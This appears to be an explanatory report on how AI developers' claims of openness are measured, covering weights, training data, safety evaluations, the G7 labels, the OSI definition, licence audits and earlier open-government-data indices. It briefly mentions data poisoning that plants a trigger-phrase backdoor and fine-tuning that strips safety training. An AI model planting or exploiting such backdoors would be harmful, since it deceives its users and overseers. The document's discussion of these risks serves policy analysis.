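# Measuring What AI Developers Disclose Behind Claims of Openness

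## What can be disclosed about an AI model and its developer

An AI model is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Many companies that build these models call the models, or themselves, open, but the word has no settled meaning. Some developers use it for a model that anyone can download, even if they disclose almost nothing about how they made it. Others mean that the data and programs used to make the model are also public. Companies also describe themselves as open about their safety tests or decisions, which has little to do with whether people can download their models. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have built tools to measure what developers actually release, and each tool starts from a list of what a developer could release.

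Each stage of making an AI model produces something the developer could publish. To build a language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, a developer gathers a large body of text, filters it, and runs a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Further training on smaller sets of examples (post-training) teaches the model to answer questions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it.

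### Weights and deployment code

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. Others post the weights for download.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes what a researcher loses without the weights. A hosted product can change from one month to the next. The paper cites a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A hosted product also puts hidden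 standing instructions from the company, filters and sometimes a web search between the user and the model, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer.

The product also returns only text, whereas someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher would check that it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", which can't be determined from the model's most likely answer alone.

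Downloadable weights solve all of these problems, because the copy on the researcher's own machine stays fixed, runs without the company's additions and exposes its internal workings. Researchers can also train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), either to adapt it to a neglected language or to test how easily its safety training can be removed. Hosted models are still useful for some research, since one harmful answer from a commercial product proves that the product can give it. Weights also let outsiders compare a company's claims about a model with what the model does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts this benefit first in its case for transparency.

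Deployment code is the software needed to run the weights properly. An incorrect set-up makes measurements of the model unreliable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two downloadable models, explains that the models are designed for conversations in a special format, and that the user's software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI published code that handles this. An evaluator without that code could easily, and unknowingly, test a weaker model than the one OpenAI built.

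### Training code and training data

Training code includes the programs that filter and process the data and those that train the model, with all their settings. An outsider who has this code can see what the developer's filters were meant to remove, rather than relying on the developer's word that filters existed. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out that a regulator could use the code to judge whether a developer took enough care to remove hazardous material. Outsiders could also detect subtle tampering, in which someone manipulates a model through the choice or order of its training examples.

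People with access to a model's training data can check things they could not learn from its weights, such as whether the data included copyrighted books, private information or the questions from an exam on which the model scored well. They can also run experiments on how models learn. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one on Olmo, a language model that the nonprofit Ai2 released with its data, its code and snapshots from different points in training. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and then forget them, which nobody could have done with the weights alone.

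Even if a developer publishes all of it, an outsider cannot easily confirm that the weights came from the published data. Ordinary software is easy to check by rebuilding the program from the published code and comparing the two copies bit by bit, but Zingg and colleagues found no practical equivalent for language models. Training twice on the same data with the same code gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford the second run. Methods for verifying a training run exist, but they work on models of around a billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. Training inside sealed hardware is another option, but outsiders must then trust whoever vouches for the hardware, usually the chip's manufacturer, instead of the developer. Nobody can read the data closely enough to be sure of its contents either, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a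 hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off.

Because of this limit, even a full release requires some trust in the developer. But full release makes deception harder to hide, because outsiders can analyse the data, probe the weights and retrain parts of the model. They can't do this when the developer only offers a hosted model.

### Safety evaluations and governance records

Safety evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, such as by assisting with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and how reliably it refuses to. Developers report the results in a document called a system card or model card. Anyone with the weights can rerun many of these tests, but some require resources that only the developer has. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used its own training tools to make versions of the larger model that simulated what an attacker might build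 for biology and for hacking, and it did not release those versions. Without the published results, outsiders could run their own attacks, but they would not know what OpenAI had learned about the danger before it released the model.

Governance records include a company's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also show who reviewed the test results, who could stop a release, and how the company handled incidents and staff objections. Examining the model cannot recover any of this, because the weights are the same whether the safety team approved the release or objected and was overruled. Outsiders can use the records to check whether the company followed its own rules.

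The gpt-oss card discloses a little about OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the attack simulations and concluded that even the altered versions of the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold in biology and hacking. All of this is self-reported, but an appendix at least lists recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt alongside those it followed.

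### The G7 labels

On 29 May 2026 in Paris, the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a common vocabulary for part of this list. The G7 *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) sets out four labels, which apply only to AI that developers release free of charge, with weights and deployment code.

| Label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
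|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | All of it, or data information where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial activity |

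An open source licence here means one that lets anyone use, inspect, modify and share the material without restrictions. Many researchers call any model with downloadable weights "open-weight", whatever its licence, so their category includes the bottom two rows.

Data information is a description detailed enough to stand in for data that the developer cannot share. The ministers ask for the origin, scope and selection of all the data, the methods of labelling and filtering, and a list of where to obtain any data that is publicly available or for sale. The Open Source Initiative, which helped to draft the text, notes that its own Open Source AI Definition is less strict about when a developer may leave data out. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the paper on the German model Soofi S, promises a full list of sources with the amount of text from each,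 but only summary statistics for one commercially licensed source. According to the paper, outsiders can rebuild about 99 per cent of the data mixture.

The ministers treat openness as a spectrum and ask developers to say where on it a model falls. At a minimum, they say, anyone who describes an AI as "open" should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. The document is a non-binding reference, so developers don't have to do this.

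RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* offers an early trial of the labels. The analyst firm applied them to 68 prominent models, chosen for competitiveness, and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualified as Open Source AI. DeepSeek came nearest, having published some of its training code. Open Source AI models do exist outside this sample. Zingg and colleagues list thirteen models with open weights, data and training pipeline as of October 2026, under a rule that allows some missing data. None of the thirteen is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

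The labels also lose information because they rank models on a single scale. Zingg and colleagues class Zyphra's Zamba2 as a model with open data but without an open training pipeline. On the G7 scale, it can be labeled no higher than Open Weights AI, the same label as a model whose developer discloses nothing about its data.

A larger gap is that the G7 ministers' list of the elements of openness omits safety evaluations and company governance. The list names use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data, though the ministers describe it as not exhaustive. A wider definition was available from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which also counts documentation, safety tooling and computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Under the G7 scheme, a developer could earn the top label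 without publishing any safety tests, while a company that withholds its weights gets no label even if it publishes hundreds of pages of test results.

### An example: gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, which puts them in the Open Weights AI row. The model card describes the engineering in detail, including the number of layers, the internal dimensions and the computing time for the larger model, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It covers the data for the main round of training in three sentences: the text ran to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge; OpenAI filtered it for harmful content, especially on biological weapons; and the model's knowledge stops in June 2024. It covers the post-training data in one sentence. *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI's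 launch announcement, adds that the text was mostly English.

The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that records the openness of models under fourteen headings, shows the same pattern. Its entry for gpt-oss has links under weights but nothing under training data, training code or datasheet (a structured description of a dataset).

The omission matters for safety as much as for scholarship. Anyone can download gpt-oss and test how often it refuses a dangerous request, so *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) goes too far in arguing that outsiders cannot verify safety claims without the training data and post-training methods. But the argument does apply to OpenAI's claim about filtering. Testers can probe the model's knowledge of pathogens, but they cannot tell what the filter removed, what it missed, or how much filtering accounts for the gaps in that knowledge.

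### Disclosure and access

Disclosure makes something public. Access lets a particular outsider examine a model, its data or its records, or question the developer's staff, even if nothing is published. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that debates about openness increasingly focus on which elements developers disclose, to whom and under what conditions. OpenAI provided both disclosure and access for gpt-oss by publishing the weights and separately seeking feedback from outside safety experts on its simulated attacks.

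*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do after release, including monitoring use, updating safeguards and cutting off users, and notes that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. Developers therefore have legitimate reasons to show some things only to a few people. Access to the weights helps attackers remove safeguards, and publishing training data exposes developers to lawsuits over copyright and privacy. But the public then has to rely on the people whom the company let in, and on the terms that the company set for them.

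Even when a large model is publicly released, researchers cannot use it without the computers to run it. Michaelov and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that lets researchers examine the internal states of downloadable models for free.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming openness while withholding what the claim implies. Smith and colleagues describe companies that market systems as open to sway regulators, policymakers and customers, but withhold the parts needed for serious scrutiny. A developer that promises only weights and releases them is not open-washing, however little else it publishes. OpenAI's documents accurately describe gpt-oss as "open-weight", but the model's name is less precise, since "OSS" usually stands for "open source software".

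Users are less easily misled than the term "openwashing" suggests. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that members knew which components were missing from "open" releases and argued about it. Many saw little practical value in full training pipelines because they could never afford to retrain a model. The study concludes that critics should apply the term more precisely. The G7's minimum rule would help because once a developer names the components, others have a specific claim to check.

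### What every measure has to choose

Measuring openness requires choosing a unit, such as a model, a model family or a company, as well as the components to count. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list OpenAI's GPT family as having downloadable weights, while Zingg and colleagues classify the GPT-5 family as "fully closed". Both are right, because a table of whole families can list a family as downloadable on the basis of one release, even if the family also includes closed models. A measure of companies could also include governance records, which measures of models tend to leave out.

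There are also three ways to get the evidence: the developer can fill in a questionnaire, outsiders can read what the developer has published, or outsiders can try to obtain or test something and record what happens. Reading is only partly independent, because the outsider is grading the developer's own documents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, instructs annotators to read a model's online card or its accompanying paper and grade the account of the training data in steps, from no information, through a general phrase such as "web data", to a detailed list of proprietary sources. An annotator has no way to tell whether that account is true.

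Finally, the measure can be a pass-or-fail test or an additive score. A pass-or-fail test, such as each of the G7 labels, requires every condition to be met. An additive score, such as that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, lets points gained in one area make up for points missed in another. Suppose each of the fourteen headings in the European index were worth one point. A developer that kept its training data secret would lose two points for data, one for the datasheet and probably one for the licence, but could still score ten. If it also offered no data information, it could not call its model Open Source AI under the G7 labels, whatever else it had published.

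## Licence and definition tests

The oldest measure of openness is a pass-or-fail test for software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions. The source code must be available, and anyone must be allowed to redistribute the program, change it and share the result. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, so a licence that bars competitors or the military fails. Most of the other conditions stop developers from restricting these rights indirectly, such as by tying the licence to a single product. Thel​ist supports four freedoms from the older free software movement: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it.

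This test is easy to apply to software. The OSI reviews a licence once, and after that any program released under the licence with its source code passes. Two people who apply the test separately will nearly always agree.

### Why the software test fits models badly

A programmer writes source code, and a computer translates it into the program that runs. A model's weights come from training, and no person can read them. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many shared software projects, compares the weights to a stream of data and doubts that they contain anything copyright protects. Most open source licences work by permitting what copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover the weights, it is unclear what the licence grants.

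People also disagree about what a model's "source" is. The European Open Source AI Index describes one camp that would settle for the training code and another that considers the training data just as essential. The weights could also count as the source, because software developers usually take "source" to mean the form in which a programmer would prefer to change the program. In *open weights open source*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that a company that wants to change its model normally fine-tunes the weights instead of editing the data and retraining. On this view, a developer that posts the weights has posted the source. Some of the Reddit users in *Open AI in the Wild* note that software licences never required a program's icons and other static files to be open, as long as users could substitute their own.

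The argument from fine-tuning is right about modifying a model, but it is much weaker when applied to studying one. Source code supports both freedoms, since a programmer can use the same files to change a program, see how it works and look for deliberate flaws. A model's weights are enough for most modifications, but many questions about why the model behaves as it does can be traced back to its training data.

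### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, and its November 2026 newsletter still links to that version. The definition applies the four freedoms to AI and adds that nobody can exercise them without the "preferred form to make modifications". The OSI divides that form into parameters, code and data information, and a release must include all three.

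The developer must offer the parameters, which are the weights and any other configuration settings, under terms that the OSI approves. The OSI deliberately left open whether weights need a licence, because courts have not settled whether anybody owns them.

The code requirement covers the complete source code for training and running the system. This code includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training code with the settings used, and the validation and testing code. All of it must carry an OSI-approved licence.

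For data, the definition requires "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system so that a ...". For all the data, including any that it cannot share, the developer must give the same details that the G7 ministers later adopted, from the data's origin to where others can get it.

The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* quotes an earlier draft that ended with the words "using the same or similar data", which version 1.0 dropped. The draft was explicit that someone rebuilding the system might have to use other data, whereas the final text doesn't specify which data they would use.

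This part of the test is much harder to apply than a licence check. "Substantially equivalent" has no numerical threshold, and the only sure way to test a description would be to train a second model from it. In practice, an assessor reads the description and makes a judgement. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* concludes that somebody has to check each AI system individually, as well as its licences. The OSI can't approve a dataset description once and let thousands of models reuse it.

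The definition also applies to parts of a system. A developer that wants to call its weights "open source" must supply the data information and code behind them. OpenAI's gpt-oss therefore does not meet the definition, even though its weights carry an OSI-approved licence.

### The dispute over data

Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a language model without fully public data is not truly open source, because outsiders cannot fully reproduce it and because transparency and security suffer. A list of sources is a poor substitute for the dataset, since after two years some of the web pages will have changed and others will be gone. Someone working from the list then might still build a model of similar quality, but could not use that model to check what was in the original data.

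The OSI gave mainly legal reasons in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*: laws that permit training on data often limit resharing it, privacy rules let people control sensitive facts about themselves, and communities protect much Indigenous knowledge in ways that don't fit open licences. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could publish everything else and still fail a test that required publication of all the training data. Dolan told TechTarget that such a strict definition would in effect rule out open distribution, since developers often train on data they cannot share.

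EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that supports open data and has released models with their data and code, endorsed the definition despite the critics' objections. Its director, Stella Biderman, said the definition served the needs of independent researchers, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. The article predicted that developers that release models but keep their training data private, Meta in particular, would object to providing even a detailed description of that data.

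The defenders are right that some data cannot be published, but version 1.0 gives developers more leeway than this justifies. It requires them to describe all their data but does not state that they must share what they can. A company could withhold a dataset only to keep an advantage over its rivals and still pass, if it described the dataset well enough.

The G7 ministers narrowed this exception to data whose sharing is "legally or technically impossible", so commercial secrecy no longer qualifies. Read literally, the wording also excludes dataset size, which RedMonk lists among the practical objections to publishing data, because size makes publication inconvenient rather than impossible. The OSI points out that the G7 wording is less demanding in another respect, since it asks for data information only about the missing data, while the OSI asks for it in every case.

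The new G7 text does not specify who decides what is impossible, and the legal excuse will often be strongest for developers who trained on material they had no clear right to copy. Its glossary also omits the skilled person and the equivalent system, which were the only standard for how much detail is enough. The glossary introduces its list of details with "must should include", apparently a leftover from editing, so it is unclear whether the list is compulsory.

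### How many models pass

In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights. Its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI's AI definition requires. Mozilla prints the ten points of the OSI's software definition beside this result, but those points don't mention training data. RedMonk's survey a few months earlier used the G7 labels and also found no Open Source AI among its 40 downloadable models. Some developers had made partial disclosures. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code, and Meta had published scripts for fine-tuning.

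Fuller releases exist outside Mozilla's sample, as they do outside RedMonk's. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with weights, data and training code. Mozilla chose notable releases and RedMonk chose competitive ones, so both findings apply to the models that attract the most attention.

TechTarget reports that the OSI first pushed to require the training data itself, then settled for documentation of it. That concession disappointed critics and has not persuaded the leading developers to adopt the definition. RedMonk calls adoption "minimal" after two years, but suggests that a strict definition that few use may not be a bad thing, provided that companies say "open weights" and keep the old meaning of "open source".

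The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* is more hopeful, noting that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, though it adds that this does not make them open source AI. A pass-or-fail test does not show how close a model comes to meeting the definition. A developer that publishes all its code but omits one dataset description gets the same result as one that publishes only weights under a restrictive licence. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) calls this a "take it or leave it" approach and contrasts it with the Linux Foundation's three-tier framework.

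### What the licences contain

Reading the licence is still the easy part of the test, and it catches a good deal. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a project in collaboration with the OSI, examined the licences of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. Custom licences from large developers tend to use the language of open source and then take some of it back:

- Alibaba's Qwen licence requires a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence does the same at 700 million.
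- The Llama 4 licence withholds the rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people who live in the European Union and companies based there.
- xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models.
- One DeepSeek licence bans military use. TechTarget notes that DeepSeek has since moved to the standard MIT licence.

As written, each of these fails the software definition because it discriminates against a group or a use. The project also found that most developers put their largest models under custom licences and used standard licences for smaller or older models. Counting all of a company's releases will therefore make the company look more open than its largest models are.

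The project's widest search covered 20,069 models with the word "open" in their name or metadata. About 28 per cent had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, the two most popular open source licences, and 58 per cent had no known licence. This is weak evidence of open-washing, since a model can match the search without its maker claiming anything about openness. It does show that many people upload models to Hugging Face without saying how others may use them.

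### Audits of licences in use

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have run two much larger audits, which follow licences from datasets to models to the applications that use them.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that load any of about 9,000 popular models, and compared the licences at each step from dataset to model to application. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, the application's licence dropped conditions that the model's licence imposed. They call this licence drift. In most cases, the model had an AI-specific licence that restricts its use, and the application had a permissive licence without those restrictions.

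The headline rate of 35.5 per cent depends heavily on how one reads the law. When the researchers applied the European Commission's table of compatible licences to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and with a table from an earlier study it fell to 1.1 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own table because the others omit the conditions in AI licences, which is a fair point. But they identified a model's use by the line of code that loads it. A program that downloads the model when it runs arguably doesn't redistribute anything, and its author may be free to choose any licence for the surrounding code. The headline rate is better read as the share of cases where a user would not learn of the restrictions from the application's licence than as a rate of legal violations.

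The second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined models and datasets labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. These licences allow almost any use, provided that anyone who passes the material on includes the licence text and the copyright notice. The researchers selected supply chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all carried one of these labels, downloaded the files that normally contain legal notices, and searched them with a standard licence scanner.

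| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of the 462 models and datasets from the fifteen most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face with material in the sample, 7 had both documents. Even where a model had complete paperwork, only 5.75 per cent of its links to applications preserved the copyright notice.

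Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing", a term that implies deceit, although they did not try to infer anyone's intentions. Their explanation is that GitHub users expect a licence file, while Hugging Face users choose a licence as a tag on the model's page. They argue that missing text can put reuse outside the licence, but the legal risk is uncertain, and they note that they are not lawyers. Their scanner could miss text in unusual places, but a check against full scans put its coverage at 93.6 per cent, far too high for missed text to explain the gap.

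Ai2's results show that the audit has little to do with disclosure in the wider sense. Few developers disclose more than Ai2, the maker of Olmo, yet only 5.1 per cent of its audited material included a licence text. A developer could add the missing texts in an afternoon without revealing anything new about a model. The preparation of the sample produced a more informative figure for outsiders: only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named any training dataset in their metadata.

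### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Linux Foundation has tried to fix the legal mismatch with a new licence, OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). It released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, and NVIDIA adopted it for several families of models. The one-page licence covers everything the developer chooses to release, including weights, code, data and documents, under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Users must keep the licence and notices when they pass the material on, but may use the model's outputs as they like. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a census by the licence's own promoters, had found 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August.

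The disputed clause ends a user's rights if the user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause for patents only. Extending the clause to copyright was the only substantive change from version 1.0, according to *For Approval* (2026), the application Dolan sent to the OSI on 13 August. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that this may go too far for programmers who believe AI companies misused their code as training data. Such a programmer would have to choose between suing and using the model. In the OSI's review, the open source lawyer Pamela Chestek objected that users could lose their rights "at the licensor's whim".

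OpenMDW sets out what people may do with the material they receive, and deliberately lets the developer choose what to release. Developers can properly use it whether they release only weights or the whole dataset. Wide adoption could clear up much of the confusion that the audits found, but it would not bring any model closer to meeting the OSI's data requirement.

### The European exemptions

The open source label also has legal benefits in the European Union, where the AI Act exempts open source releases from some of the duties it places on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

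Under the European Commission's guidelines, a release qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence fails if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or requires large companies to seek permission, which rules out the user thresholds in the Qwen and Llama licences. Developers also can't charge for the model, directly or by making it available only on a site with paid advertising.

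On safety the Commission is more lenient than the OSI. A developer may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. The same clause would break the OSI's rule that people may use a system for any purpose. "Open source" therefore has at least three official or semi-official meanings for AI:

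| | OSI definition 1.0 | G7 "Open Source AI" | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Full description | All of it, or data information where sharing is impossible | Summary, under a separate duty |
| Safety limits on use | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if proportionate |
| Safety test results | Not required | Not required | Not required |

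*Open Source and AI*, by the consultancy inno3, calls the Act's version of open source minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor any practical chance of replicating the model. Companies have a reason to claim the label, since a developer can avoid some paperwork by publishing weights under a suitable licence without disclosing how it trained them. This exemption matters mostly for models below the frontier, because *Recital 104* of the Act withholds it from models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe and secure, whatever the licence.

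The exemption for smaller open source models lets developers skip documentation that includes how they tested the model and what they found. Regulators can request these results from the maker of a closed model, but not under the same rule from the maker of an equally capable open one. The exemption is based on the idea that published weights already make a model transparent, but weights do not reveal the developer's test results.

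### Safety testing and conduct

The OSI's definition requires the code used for validation and testing, which is the closest it comes to covering safety testing. It does not require the test results, or that any of the tests concern safety. A developer could therefore skip every test for dangerous abilities and still meet the definition, as with the G7 labels.

A licence that bans military or harmful uses keeps a model from counting as open source. It also gives little protection against careless users, let alone hostile ones, because applications built on the model rarely keep such licences. In the first Queen's University audit, only 0.4 per cent of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

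These licences set out what users may do and place almost no duties on the developer. OpenMDW, for example, offers the model "as is" and makes users solely responsible for any due diligence or other investigation of the material. Users are free to look for dangers in the model, but the developer does not promise that it has already done so or that it would report what it found.

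## Audits of open government data

Governments promised openness before AI developers did. According to the Open Data Barometer's *Executive Summary*, more than 55 per cent of the countries surveyed had policies on open government data by 2013. Such policies commit officials to publishing records like budgets, maps and election results for anyone to reuse. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu (2019), in *Measurement*, trace outside checks on what governments published to 2012, when the nonprofit Open Knowledge Foundation launched an Open Data Census. These audits have a longer record than the tools built for AI. They also go further than a licence test, because auditors look for the data itself and note whether they can find, download and use it.

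### The Global Open Data Index

The Open Knowledge Foundation published its first Global Open Data Index in 2013. The last edition, for 2016/17, covered 94 places (mostly countries) and 15 categories of data, from budgets to water quality. According to the foundation's *Methodology*, volunteers looked for each kind of data in a place they knew and answered a fixed list of questions about it. The foundation found these volunteers through referrals, social media and events, hired local coordinators to recruit more, and dropped any place that lacked a submission in even one category. The selection of places therefore depended on who volunteered and was not random.

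An expert reviewer then checked each submission. In early editions the reviewers worked country by country, which helped with languages and local context but led to inconsistent standards. Some submitters had graded data that was too heavily summarised to use. From 2015 the foundation gave each reviewer one category to check across all places. A reviewer who has looked at 94 national budgets knows where governments tend to publish them and what a complete one contains. The reviewers kept diaries of the hard cases. Staff also went back to the source of every dataset with a perfect score, which could catch a dataset that wrongly passed but not one that wrongly failed.

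A dataset scored zero unless the volunteers and reviewers found a version online with the required content. A budget had to cover each ministry or agency, describe its sections and break the spending down further, for example by programme. Election results had to be reported for each polling station, because district totals don't let outsiders check each stage of the count.

Data with the right content could then earn points on six questions. The table shows how they apply to two otherwise faultless versions of a government budget, one published only as a PDF and the other as a spreadsheet that people must register to download.

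| Question | Points available | PDF budget | Spreadsheet behind registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online without registration | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Free of charge | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Downloadable at once | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Up to date | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Open licence | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Open, machine-readable format | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **85** |

In a machine-readable file, a computer can pick out and change single elements, such as the figure for one ministry. A PDF is made for reading and printing, so anyone who wants to analyse the budget has to extract the numbers first. The foundation calls such a format "practically unusable", yet the index lists the budget as 80 per cent open. The methodology states that "Only 100% means that the data is open", so the budget does not count as open despite its score.

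An additive score treats all missing points alike. A spreadsheet without an open licence also scores 80, but its defect is legal, and technical skill cannot fix it. Averaging scores across datasets hides even more. Suppose country A publishes all 15 datasets as openly licensed PDFs, while country B publishes ten fully open datasets and nothing in the other five categories. A averages 80 to B's 67, although only B has published any open data.

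The foundation chose this design to show governments what they already had online and how to improve it. An official who sees full marks for everything except file format knows what to fix, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give that official's government the same result as one that publishes nothing. The points are therefore useful for deciding what to do next, while a pass-or-fail result is useful for deciding whether a claim of openness is true. An audit can easily report both, and readers go wrong mainly when they treat a high score as a pass.

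### The Open Data Barometer

The World Wide Web Foundation, a nonprofit founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, ran a parallel audit, the Open Data Barometer, using paid experts instead of volunteers. The Barometer's *Method* describes the second edition, published in January 2015. Specialists on each country answered survey questions on a scale from 0 to 10, such as how well the government resourced its open data programme, and cited evidence for every score. Technical experts used the specialists' material to complete a ten-question checklist for each of 15 kinds of data, and other reviewers checked their answers.

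The checklist is also worth 100 points:

- 5 points if the data exists, and 10 if the government has put it online in any form
- 15 points each if it is machine-readable, available in bulk (as a whole, not record by record), free, and openly licensed
- 10 points if it is up to date
- 5 points each if publication looks sustainable, if the data is easy to find, and if its key elements have their own web addresses

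Unlike the index, the Barometer makes points on later questions depend on earlier answers. A dataset that isn't machine-readable gets no points for being free, openly licensed or anything else further down the list. The PDF budget therefore scores 15 in the Barometer, for existing and being online, compared with 80 in the index. An outdated PDF would score 5 less in the Barometer. The two teams would agree on every fact about the file, but they disagree about how much credit a PDF deserves. A PDF may be quite useful to a citizen who wants to read the budget but of little use to a programmer who wants to compare it with last year's.

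The Barometer separately classified each dataset as open or not, based on the four questions worth 15 points each. Its summary statistics use this classification, so the headline percentages don't depend on the weights.

The country rankings measure more than the openness of data. In the second edition, only half of a country's overall score came from the datasets. The rest came from evidence of impact and from the country's readiness to benefit from open data, which included the share of people online and a rating of political freedom. In the fourth edition, the United Kingdom scored 100 overall but only 1 out of 10 for the impact of its open data on inclusion. So a score of 100 did not mean that a country had full marks on every measure or that all of its data was open.

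### How much data was open

Both audits found that roughly nine datasets in ten were not open. In the 2016/17 index, 10 per cent of 1,410 datasets were open, according to *FOIA This! The Depressing State of Open Data*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In the fourth edition of the Barometer, 7 per cent of 1,725 datasets in 115 countries were open. This agreement is only limited reassurance that neither result was due to who did the checking, because the Barometer's team had deliberately aligned several of its category definitions with those of the index.

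The Web Foundation's *Global Report* sets the results of all four editions side by side:

| Barometer edition | Fully open | Machine-readable | Openly licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (October 2013) | 7% | 37% | 12% |
| Second (January 2015) | 10% | 41% | 14% |
| Third (April 2016) | 10% | 55% | 24% |
| Fourth (May 2017) | 7% | 53% | 26% |

The share of datasets that met every condition ended where it had started, even though the share with an open licence more than doubled, because the improvements rarely occurred in the same dataset. Someone who followed only the last two columns would have concluded that governments were opening up quickly.

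The Barometer grew from 77 countries to 115, and the added countries may have pulled the later figures down. They can't explain the whole drop, because the number of open datasets also fell slightly between the second and fourth editions, even though the auditors examined over 400 more datasets. The Open Data Barometer's *Global Report* for the third edition counted 130 open datasets in the second, while seven per cent of the 1,725 in the fourth is about 120.

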